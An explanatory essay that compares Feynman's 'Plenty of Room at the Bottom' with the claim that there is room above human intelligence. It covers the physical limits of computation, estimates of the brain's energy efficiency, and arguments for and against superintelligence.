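# Feynman's "Plenty of Room at the Bottom" and the claim that there is room above human intelligence

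## What Feynman and Cegłowski said

The physicist Richard Feynman gave the lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" on 29 December 1959 at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Pasadena, California. He argued that the laws of physics allow people to write, build and compute on a far smaller scale than anyone then did. Nanotechnologists later adopted the lecture as a founding text, and writers on artificial intelligence changed the "Bottom" in its title to "Top". In 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski called one premise of the case for superintelligence "Plenty of Room at the Top". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

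The upward version of the phrase conflates the claim that computers can get much faster with the claim that minds can get much smarter than human minds. Both claims are about headroom, the distance between what exists now and the most that is possible. But headroom in hardware and headroom in intelligence are different quantities, and evidence about one may be of little use in estimating the other.

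### "Room" and "plenty of room"

The Caltech magazine *Engineering and Science* printed Feynman's lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* in February 1960. Feynman (1960) began with examples of miniaturization that people had described to him, including a device that could write the Lord's Prayer on the head of a pin. He found this primitive and asked why nobody could write all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica there.

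The head of a pin is a sixteenth of an inch across. Magnified 25,000 times, it would be about 130 feet wide and have the same area as all the pages of the encyclopaedia together, so the text has to shrink by that factor to fit. Feynman checked whether the smallest printed mark would still contain enough atoms. The finest dot that the eye can resolve is about 1/120 of an inch wide. After the reduction it is 80 angstroms wide (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre), or 32 atoms across in an ordinary metal. Its area then holds about 1,000 atoms, enough for an engraver to make one dot larger than the next, as half-tone printing requires. The result could be read with methods of the day, by taking a plastic mould of the raised letters, making a silica film from it, shadowing the film with gold and viewing it under an electron microscope. Writing the text was harder, and Feynman admitted that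 no standard technique existed. He suggested running the microscope's lenses backwards to focus a beam of ions on a very small spot.

At the same scale, Feynman said, the 24 million or so volumes of interest in the world's libraries would fit on a million pinheads. Together, the pinheads would cover about three square yards, roughly the area of a pamphlet's pages.

So far Feynman claimed to have shown only that there is "room", meaning that people could make things smaller in a practical way. To show that there is "plenty of room", he stopped discussing how to do it and considered only "what is possible according to the laws of physics". In this sense, a thing is "possible in principle" if no known law of physics rules it out, whether or not anyone knows how to do it. Anti-gravity was his example of something that fails this test, because it could exist only if the laws are different from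 what physicists think.

Under this rule he worked the library example again. He replaced the pictures of pages with a code of six or seven bits per letter, and he used the inside of the material as well as its surface. Each bit would be a cube of metal 5 atoms wide, or a little over 100 atoms, with some to spare in case a few drift away. All the world's books came to about 10^15 bits, or 10^17 atoms. Feynman said they would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, the smallest speck of dust the eye can make out, where the earlier version had needed a pamphlet. A cube of 10^17 atoms has about 460,000 atoms along each edge. At 2.5 angstroms per atom (the spacing implied by his pinhead figures), the edge is 0.12 millimetres long, close to Feynman's 1/200 of an inch, which is 0.127 millimetres.

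Feynman also had a working example. He pointed out that DNA stores information using about 50 atoms per bit, half the number he had allowed for. DNA is stronger evidence than the absence of a known law against such dense storage, because it shows that no overlooked law prevents it, at least up to the density that cells already reach.

The anthropologist Christopher Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, counts five places where Feynman tells the audience that he does not know how to do something but that it violates no law of physics. Feynman did accept physical limits, such as that nobody can arrange atoms in chemically unstable patterns and that no signal travels faster than light. He was warier of limits that rest on a theorem. Theorems proved that electron microscopes of the existing design had reached their best possible resolution, but Feynman replied that "in every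 theorem there are assumptions" and asked why the lens's field had to be symmetrical, as the proof assumed.

Such reasoning can establish how much room there is, but not when a product will arrive, what it will cost or whether anyone will want it. Feynman overstepped his own rule when he said that people were not doing these things "simply because we haven't yet gotten around to it". That is a claim about how hard the work is, which does not follow from the laws of physics. Fifty years later, an editorial in Nature Nanotechnology (2009) noted that he had got some things right and some wrong.

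### The computer the size of the Pentagon

Retellings of the lecture usually omit a passage that bears directly on machine intelligence. The New Atlantis (2009) mentions the miniaturization of computers in half a sentence, Toumey's summary lists components 10 to 100 atoms in diameter, and the editorial in Nature Nanotechnology doesn't mention computers. None reports what Feynman thought the smaller machines would be able to do.

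Computers in 1959 filled rooms. Feynman wanted wires 10 or 100 atoms thick and circuits a few thousand angstroms across, so that computers could become more complicated "by several orders of magnitude". "If they had millions of times as ...", he said. He meant that a machine would have time to work out the best way of doing a calculation before it began, and could use its experience to choose a better method than its programmers would have given it.

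Feynman then turned to face recognition. A person can recognise a face at a different distance or in a different light, but no machine of the time could do so, or even tell quickly that a picture showed a man. He attributed the difference to the brain having enormously more elements than a computer, and to those elements being microscopic. A computer with the brain's abilities, built from the parts of 1959, would perhaps be the size of the Pentagon. There might not be enough germanium in the world for its transistors, and it would need the output of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, to run. It would also be slow, because signals cannot travel faster than light and would take time to cross such a large machine. To keep getting faster, computers would eventually have to get smaller. "But there is plenty of room to make them smaller", he added, since he could see nothing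 in the laws of physics to prevent it.

The physical half of this argument is sound by Feynman's rule, and the brain supports it, because it is a compact arrangement of ordinary matter that recognises faces. The claim that a machine with more elements would have judgment is much weaker. Feynman supported it only by comparing numbers, and he did not ask what program the enlarged machine would run. Nearly forty years later, Bostrom wrote that "Superintelligence requires software as well as hardware".

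When Feynman compared computers with the brain, he also claimed no ability for them that people lack, apart from his remark about choosing better methods of calculation. According to Open Culture's *Will Machines Ever Truly Think?*, someone asked him in 1985 whether machines would ever be more intelligent than human beings, and he answered that it depends on how one defines intelligence.

### Cegłowski's six premises

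Cegłowski gave his talk at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for web developers, on 29 October 2016, and posted the text on his site as *Superintelligence* (2016), at Idle Words. His target was a book of the same name. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that a machine intelligence could rapidly outgrow human control, with disastrous results. Cegłowski thinks this argument "somewhat silly", but before attacking it he sets out six premises that it needs:

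1. "Proof of Concept": thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. "No Quantum Shenanigans": the mind arises from ordinary physics, so with enough knowledge people could reproduce a brain's behaviour in electronics.
3. "Many Possible Minds": human intelligence is an accident of evolutionary history, and much smarter minds may be possible.
4. "Plenty of Room at the Top": computers can still get much smaller and faster.
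5. "Computer-Like Time Scales": an artificial mind would work, and rebuild itself, at the speed of electronics.
6. "Recursive Self-Improvement": whatever its goals, it would want to make itself a better AI, over and over.

Cegłowski's fourth premise concerns only hardware, though its title alone would probably suggest minds above the human level. He says Apple's new laptops might suggest that Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, is slowing down. But the premise requires only that hardware can in principle become smaller and faster by several more orders of magnitude. He thinks the doublings could go on for decades before they met a fundamental physical limit, as opposed to an economic or political one. These figures are consistent, since a factor of a million takes about forty years at one doubling every two years.

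The third premise is about minds. Cegłowski says there is "no physical law that puts a cap on intelligence" at the human level, and he compares evolution's fastest runner, the cheetah, with a motorcycle. He expects that some natural limit exists but sees "no a priori reason" to think that people are anywhere near it. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a human or sixty thousand times as smart, and he says nobody knows how to answer this empirical question. Bostrom himself is blunter, describing humans in a line collected at organism.earth as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".

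Cegłowski supports these two premises in different ways. For hardware, he appeals to a theory of the physical limits of computation, according to which those limits are high. For minds, there is no such theory, and he offers only the lack of a known barrier. His answers range from two to sixty thousand, which reflects the lack of a theory.

Cegłowski's list states what Bostrom needs, so it doesn't show that Cegłowski believes either premise. Still, he doesn't retract either one, and his objections are mostly to other parts of the argument. Some concern self-improvement. He says that existing AI gets better through more data and has no obvious part to tweak, and that nobody can operate on the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery. He also observes that children need years of contact with the world to become intelligent, which counts against the idea that a machine would mature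 at electronic speed. Other objections question how much power intelligence brings. For example, he says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier.

The exception is what he calls the argument from wooly definitions. He says nobody can define intelligence except by pointing to human beings, so nobody knows whether it is "a quantity that can be maximized". The human level might be a tradeoff, and a much smarter being might be crippled by despair. This does challenge the third premise, because increasing a trait can eventually do more harm than good even if no physical law limits it.

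The fullest early reply is *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. It restates eleven of his objections to the substance of the case. He does not dispute in any of them that hardware has room to improve. MIRI agrees with his objection that the terms are vaguely defined, but answers that rephrasing the debate without them changes it little.

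### Where the phrase comes from

Cegłowski never mentions Feynman, so the inferred link between the two titles rests only on their wording. Cegłowski's title may instead come from an old saying. Popik, in *There's always room at the top*, traces the saying to stories about Daniel Webster, the American lawyer and senator, who supposedly gave this answer when told that the legal profession was overcrowded. A Boston sermon of May 1852 credits Webster, at second hand, with the words "room higher up". A Maine newspaper had printed "room enough at the top" by 1866, and Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, gives the same date. By 1871 a Louisiana paper had printed a poem with the line "There is plenty of room at the top".

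Feynman's title looks like a joke on this saying, and some of his colleagues seem to have heard it that way. According to The New Atlantis, the physicist Donald Glaser recalled that young physicists who knew only the title took it to mean "There are plenty of lousy jobs in physics". Cegłowski could have taken his heading from the proverb alone, but the sentence under it suggests that he had Feynman in mind. He writes that there is "still plenty of room for computers to get smaller and faster", which is very close to Feynman's own sentence about computers. The room at Cegłowski's "top" therefore includes room to make computers smaller, as does the room at Feynman's "bottom".

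Other authors have used the phrase for other things. Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* applies it to minds. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) use "the Top" to mean the software, algorithms and hardware architecture above the transistors. This title, at least, clearly refers to Feynman's, since Conte (2020), in *SCIENCE Article on Driving Computer Performance After Moore's Law*, calls it a play on his.

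This raises the questions of how much room there is for better hardware and how much there is for better minds. Physicists can approach the first by comparing the limits on measurable quantities, such as energy, size and signal speed, with present chips and the brain. There is no agreed unit for measuring the second. A faster computer might run a mind thousands of times faster than a human one without making it any wiser, and a better mind might not need a faster computer.

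## How far chips and brains are from the limits of physics

Feynman saw no law of physics that would stop computers from shrinking, but he did not work out how much computing a given amount of energy could support. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, did so in 1961. Energy is now a more useful measure than size of how much hardware can still improve, because the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and cooling limits how densely designers can pack transistors and how fast they can run them.

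### Landauer's limit and the room left for chips

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that every logical step in a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat. Landauer corrected this: only steps that destroy information must do so. Seth Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Under the basic laws of physics, two different states never evolve into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it began as 0 or as 1, so the difference between the two starting states must survive outside the bit. It survives in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least possible heat is kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

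*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, converts erasures into FLOP, the single additions or multiplications that a computer performs. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. The paper rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in March 2025 performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so the ceiling is three million times higher, or about 21 doublings.

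In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski supposed that the doublings could go on for decades. At the two-year pace of Moore's law, 21 doublings would take 42 years. Energy efficiency has grown more slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. At that pace, 21 doublings would take 57 years. So "decades" is right if engineers can get close to Landauer's limit.

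### Why other estimates are thousands of times lower

Ho and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated how efficient chips of the present kind could become. Nearly all processors use CMOS, a family of transistor circuits that lose the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. For each FLOP, the researchers' model multiplies the energy of a switch by the number of switches, then adds the energy needed to charge the wires. The wire energy depends on the number, length and capacitance of the wires and on the square of the voltage. The researchers gave each quantity a range, drew random values from the ranges many times, and got a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers.

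Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about sixteen times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit numbers, so the ceiling for 16-bit work is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a leading GPU in 2023, achieved 1.4 × 10^12. That leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, and Ho and colleagues give even odds that progress will stop before reaching it. Epoch's summary of the paper gives a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, so even on this estimate progress could last just about long enough to count as "decades".

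Forethought accepts the 200-fold figure for present technology. The two ceilings apply to different machines. For 4-bit numbers, Forethought's method would give about 5 erasures per FLOP and a ceiling near 6 × 10^19, more than 10,000 times the CMOS ceiling. Three factors roughly explain the gap. At the midpoints of the ranges that Ho and colleagues chose, reliability accounts for a factor of about 60. A transistor holds its bit behind an energy barrier, and if that barrier were as low as Landauer's limit, heat would randomly flip the bit almost half the time. The circuit accounts for another factor of 60. Even a very lean 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation, and the control logic around it can raise the number of switches to 3,000. Wires account for a further factor of about 4.

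Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, points out that Landauer's bound assumes infinitely slow operation. A real chip has to finish each operation in a finite time, and running faster wastes energy.

None of these estimates is as firm as Landauer's limit. The figure of 10 erasures per FLOP is for an ideal machine that nobody knows how to build, and the 207-fold figure applies to a technology that engineers could one day replace. The larger gap, between today's chips and the ideal machine, is room in Feynman's sense, but the 207-fold figure is a better guide to what chip makers can do with current methods.

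### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit does not apply to a computer that erases nothing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that such a reversible computer could perform any computation. But ordinary logic constantly destroys information. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this by taking three bits and returning three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the first two, and since the inputs are still there, the machine can run the step backwards. Lloyd describes the computer as borrowing energy from a store such as a battery to perform the step, then returning it.

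Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. These circuits have to move charge gradually, which makes them slower and requires new designs. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) doubts that reversible machines could run at the speeds conventional processors need. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) treats them as a serious prospect, arguing that conventional CMOS is fast approaching its practical limits. A reversible machine would also still have to erase its errors, using at least the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit for each one.

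Lloyd's own calculation gives an outer bound that also holds for reversible machines. He asked how fast one kilogram of matter in a one-litre box could compute. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to pass from one distinguishable state to another, and that time is shorter when the system has more energy. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If E is the kilogram's entire energy, mc², the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Such a computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a plasma at a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. For ordinary matter, with roughly one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates 10^40 operations per second.

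These limits on speed take little account of heat. If each of those 10^40 operations erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, nearly two million times humanity's rate of energy use. Only an almost perfectly reversible computer could come near Lloyd's figures, and he says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach them.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

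The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, contrasts this with the 400,000 watts of a supercomputer that simulated neural tissue. Jacob Cannell, in the essay *Brain Efficiency*, argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a machine of its size. If he is right, a machine that matches the brain has little room left to improve, which makes a sudden leap beyond human ability through better hardware much less likely. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the limit, hardware that had caught up with it could keep improving for perhaps two decades at current rates, or reach the limit much sooner if machines did the research.

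Cannell's argument starts with wires, because both brains and chips consist mostly of wiring. He divides a wire into segments about one nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at the relevant energy. He assumes that each segment, like a switch, must use at least one minimal unit of energy to pass on a bit. He sets that unit at one electronvolt, about 55 times Landauer's limit, so that signals are reliable. This gives roughly 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, which fits the measured performance of wires on chips. The brain's nerve fibres carry about 10 bits per second each. Signalling over their combined length, which these figures imply is about a billion metres, would take at least 1 watt.

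The other large use of energy is at the synapse, the junction where one neuron influences another. Cannell treats each signal there as a multiplication of the incoming signal by the synapse's strength. He assumes that the more precise synapses work to about 8 bits, or 256 distinguishable levels. A synapse represents a quantity by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane, and random variation in that number grows with its square root. Telling 256 levels apart therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At a tenth of an electronvolt per particle, the brain's synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt. The synapses and wiring together need one or two watts, compared with the 10 that he allows for the brain.

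Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thought this failed a basic sanity check because he did not see how a synapse could operate within even three orders of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit. A single spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and lets thousands of ions through the membrane. The cell must then pump the molecules back in and the ions back out, and each of these events is irreversible. Cannell replied that a synapse needs many particles to be precise, and that it also stores and updates its strength.

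That answer explains why an analog synapse needs many particles, but it does not show that a mind needs analog synapses. Another critic calculated that Landauer's limit allows a digital 8-bit multiplication to use about a third of an electronvolt, compared with about 10,000 electronvolts for Cannell's synapse. The digital figure leaves out reliability and wiring, as Forethought's does. Still, the minimum energy needed to imitate a synapse may be very different from the minimum needed to do the thinking that synapses support, and Cannell estimated only the first.

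The wire argument held up less well. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes rejected the claim that losses in chip wiring are close to as low as they will ever get. A wire on a chip communicates when a transistor raises or lowers the voltage of the whole wire, so the loss depends on capacitance and voltage, not on the electron's wavelength. Cutting the voltage to a tenth would cut the loss to a hundredth. Another participant calculated that a commercial coaxial cable loses less energy per bit than Cannell's bound allows. The cable is far too thick to fit inside a chip, but a thermodynamic bound has to hold for every ordinary wire, so this exception shows that Cannell's bound is a rule of thumb about small, cheap wires.

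Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had offered a prize in 2023 for checking Cannell's essay, which drew more than a hundred technical comments. He had been sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it, but the exchange left him much more sceptical. He described himself as a layman, but judged that the model of wire segments was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. Cannell maintained that his claims had always been only about conventional, irreversible computers, and conceded that he should have said so more consistently.

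Cannell's derivation doesn't hold, but independent work supports his conclusion about chips. He estimated that the GPUs of 2021 were one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. Ho and colleagues, using measured capacitances instead of wire segments, estimated 2.3 orders of magnitude for the H100. Cannell's conclusion about the brain has no such support.

Published estimates by neuroscientists and physicists vary even more widely. According to Karbowski, sending one bit through a chemical synapse takes about 10^5 kT, and storing one bit during learning takes about 5 × 10^6 kT, which are five and nearly seven orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit. *Brain activity and cognition* (2015) reports that the blowfly visual system was measured to use about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, more than ten million times the limit. At the other extreme, *Computational capacity of pyramidal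 neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) places cortical computation at the limit, and Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, put the brain at 1.26 times the limit.

Ma and Guo modelled groups of neurons as spheres that store information in long repeating patterns of electrical activity. From the number of possible patterns, they calculated that the brain needs at least 2.37 watts for processing, and they compared this with an earlier estimate that it actually uses 3 watts for computing and communication. They call their figure a rough reference, and it is hard to believe. A minimum of 2.37 watts at body temperature implies about 8 × 10^20 bit erasures per second. With the 86 billion neurons and 5,000 synapses per neuron that Ma and Guo assume, every synapse would account for nearly two million erasures per second, although a typical synapse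 receives only a few signals in that time.

Cannell and Karbowski nearly agree on how much energy a synapse uses but disagree on what counts as computation. Cannell's 100,000 particles at a tenth of an electronvolt come to about 4 × 10^5 kT, and Karbowski gives 10^5 kT for a synaptic bit. Karbowski counts the result as one bit and finds the brain far from the limit, while Cannell counts it as a precise multiplication and finds the brain close to it. Measuring energy alone can't settle which is right, because that depends on how much of what a synapse does is necessary for thought.

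### Thinking faster

A machine could also outpace the brain by running the same steps faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* makes this case in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The supplement describes a thousand as generous, since brains do most of their work in parallel.

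This argument covers delay but leaves out energy, which Cannell addresses. If each operation uses a fixed minimum amount of energy, power rises in proportion to speed. A brain-like computer that draws 10 watts at the brain's top rate of about a thousand steps per second would draw 10 kilowatts at a million steps per second and 10 megawatts at a billion. He concludes that the brain is slow because running slowly lets it have an enormous memory while using little energy. He adds that a machine of the brain's size running at gigahertz rates would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. Critics pointed out that this temperature assumes cooling by radiation alone, whereas blood cools brains and air or liquid cools chips.

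The two claims conflict less than they seem to. By Cannell's scaling, a brain-like machine running 10,000 times faster than a person would draw 100 kilowatts, about as much as 140 H100s. It also wouldn't have to fit inside a skull. Signals in wires travel about a million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, so a machine thinking 10,000 times faster than a brain could be about a hundred times wider without increasing signal delays relative to its speed of thought. Feynman's concern about signals crossing a computer the size of the Pentagon would apply only to machines larger than that. The larger machine would have far more surface for shedding heat, though its longer wires would use more energy.

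But nobody has such a machine, and present GPUs are badly suited to the job because they keep most of a network's connection strengths in separate memory chips, centimetres from the circuits that use them. Cannell calculates that fetching every connection of a brain-sized network a hundred times per second would take 300 kilowatts. Running the network 10,000 times faster would take 3 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors, although many copies of the same mind could share each fetch. Placing memory next to the processing, as the brain does, would avoid most of this power use, so there is a great deal of room for improvement that has nothing to do with Landauer's limit.

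### Efficiency and total power

Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, that would limit only what a machine can do per joule, not how much energy it can use. Food limits the energy available to a brain. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Ho and colleagues estimate that running one for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, a tenth of the chip's price. At the same rate of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used a thousand times a brain's power would cost one or two dollars an hour to run. A machine could therefore match human ability long before it matched human efficiency. Such a machine would still have most of its efficiency gains ahead of it, which undercuts the inference that little hardware improvement would remain after machines catch up with people.

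*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues the opposite, that a superintelligence would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. It compares the brain's 12 watts with the 21 megawatts of Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer. At its rated speed, Frontier performs about 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule at the high precision that scientific simulations require. AI chips work at lower precision and, by Forethought's figure, were more than a hundred times as efficient by 2025. The paper also acknowledges that converting a nervous system's work into FLOP is at best not trivial, which weakens any comparison of this kind.

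Ho and colleagues calculate that CMOS chips running at their estimated maximum efficiency could perform about 10^35 FLOP with the energy the world used in 2021. That is some ten billion times the computation that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Forethought estimates the room for making more chips by asking how much power they could use. AI chips consumed 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or roughly five orders of magnitude, before counting any gain in efficiency or a still larger estimate for software. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add nine more orders of magnitude. Forethought deliberately leaves human constraints aside, so these figures, like Feynman's pinhead calculations, don't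 include costs or dates.

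## Whether minds can go far beyond the human level

Extra computing power makes a mind smarter only if the mind can turn it into better thinking. Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* is the fullest early argument that machines could do this. The argument runs:

1. Evolution shaped human intelligence under tight constraints. A baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, the body can feed only so much brain, and neurons are slow.
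2. Machines escape these constraints.
3. Intelligence grows as the constraints relax.
4. So minds far greater than human minds are possible.

Muehlhauser concludes that the human level is "a minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows. The claims about skulls, food and neurons are not controversial, but the premise that intelligence grows as the constraints relax is much harder to establish.

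### What machines have that brains lack

Muehlhauser lists five advantages of machines. They send signals faster than nerve fibres do. They can run long computations one step after another, whereas a brain can't quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence. They can be as large as a building or a city. Designers can build them to approximate the best rules for forming beliefs and choosing actions, which people follow poorly. They can also inspect and edit their own programs. People have almost no such access to their own minds, although even a limited trick like the method of loci, memorising a list by picturing its items along a route, greatly improves memory.

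Speed, long sequences of steps and size depend on hardware. Better rules and self-editing depend on how engineers build the machine, and the essay's treatment of these is dated. Muehlhauser had in mind machines that reason with explicit probabilities, but today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from data and are hard to interpret. Matthew Gray, who wrote MIRI's reply to Cegłowski, gives an example of self-editing that would still work. An AI that found a more efficient way to do its arithmetic could install the change, restart and run faster. It could do this without understanding its own thoughts, but the change would not improve the quality of those thoughts.

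Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than a human. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Once engineers have one machine as able as a good scientist, they can make a speed superintelligence by running it on faster hardware and a collective one by copying it. Of the three, only quality superintelligence requires the growth premise.

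### A quantity without a unit

In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski explains the intuition behind the growth premise by comparing a cheetah with a motorcycle. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. Evolution could not produce a motorcycle directly, but it produced people, who then built one. Similarly, people, or machines built by people, may be able to create minds that evolution on Earth could never produce.

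A cheetah runs at about 30 metres per second, and light travels ten million times faster. The comparison shows that the best product of evolution need not be the best that physics allows. It can't show how much better a mind could be, because intelligence, unlike speed, has no unit and no known maximum.

Even ranking the gaps between animals depends on the choice of scale. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives figures for the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size adjusted for body size: 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (5 against 3), but smaller as a difference (2 points against 5).

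The essay discusses Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, an AI that reached the average human level might pass Einstein almost immediately. But the researcher Katja Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. One explanation in the essay is that the human range is enormous because evolution raised human intelligence a very long way in a short time. That would support the growth premise, because it would suggest that past some threshold a designer can get more intelligence just by adding more of the same ingredients, as adding hydrogen makes a bigger hydrogen bomb.

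The wide range of human intelligence is better evidence than a list of hardware advantages because it concerns intelligence itself, but it is still weak. Grace points out that harmful mutations make some people worse at thinking than others, much as breaking a random part makes a machine worse. If the range comes from such damage, we can learn little from it about how hard it is to improve on the best human brain.

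### Could the human level be a trade-off?

Cegłowski suggests that the human level of intelligence might be a trade-off. He is also wary of treating intelligence like processor speed, as if any sufficiently smart mind could imitate any less intelligent one.

Gray sets aside the disputed term "general intelligence" and discusses problem solving instead. People who have more working memory or think faster do better at almost all demanding mental tasks. Humans build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines with abilities that evolved for other purposes, and the brain has no module dedicated to marine engineering. Some abilities must therefore be very general.

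That answers the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't address the trade-off. More working memory may help everyone within the human range but stop helping, or start to do harm, somewhere above it. Whether a trade-off affects machines depends on its source. If larger brains need too much food or make childbirth too dangerous, that trade-off doesn't apply to machines. A trade-off in thinking itself, such as despair that comes with understanding, would affect them too. Cegłowski gives no evidence for such a trade-off, nor does Gray give any against it.

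### What a formal definition provides

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to turn intelligence into a number. They define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

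The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher. Programs that also remember earlier moves or plan ahead score higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward.

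So intelligence has a ceiling by this definition. But no computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Real objects can approach the limit set by the speed of light, but nobody knows how close a physical machine could come to AIXI.

The definition doesn't establish how far below the ceiling humans are, either. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. A mind could therefore be sixty thousand times as smart as a person, which is Cegłowski's upper figure, only if people score below 1/60,000. Nobody has calculated a human score, and Legg and Hutter say that even comparing two complex agents is usually difficult. Scores also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter expect this choice to change K by only a small constant, but K is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about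 a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights have no justification.

AI companies can measure a model's pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of it in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Loss has a floor, since no reader could predict every next word. But it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A model near the floor would predict text almost as well as possible, but its loss would not show how smart it was.

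### Single minds and civilisations

Cegłowski also objects that intelligence belongs to a civilisation more than to any one mind. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* include a brilliant professor, yet they can't build a boat. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he says, they would need centuries to start making microchips again.

Gray thinks this "seems reversed", because machines can pool their abilities more easily than people can. He imagines a server rack as several villages of Einsteins, one on each circuit board. Adding another means copying a file, and whatever one of them learns can quickly reach the rest. They all start with humanity's accumulated knowledge, and they could learn from far more experience than a person could. He calculates that a medical system trained on one year of records from Britain's National Health Service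 would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of a doctor's practice.

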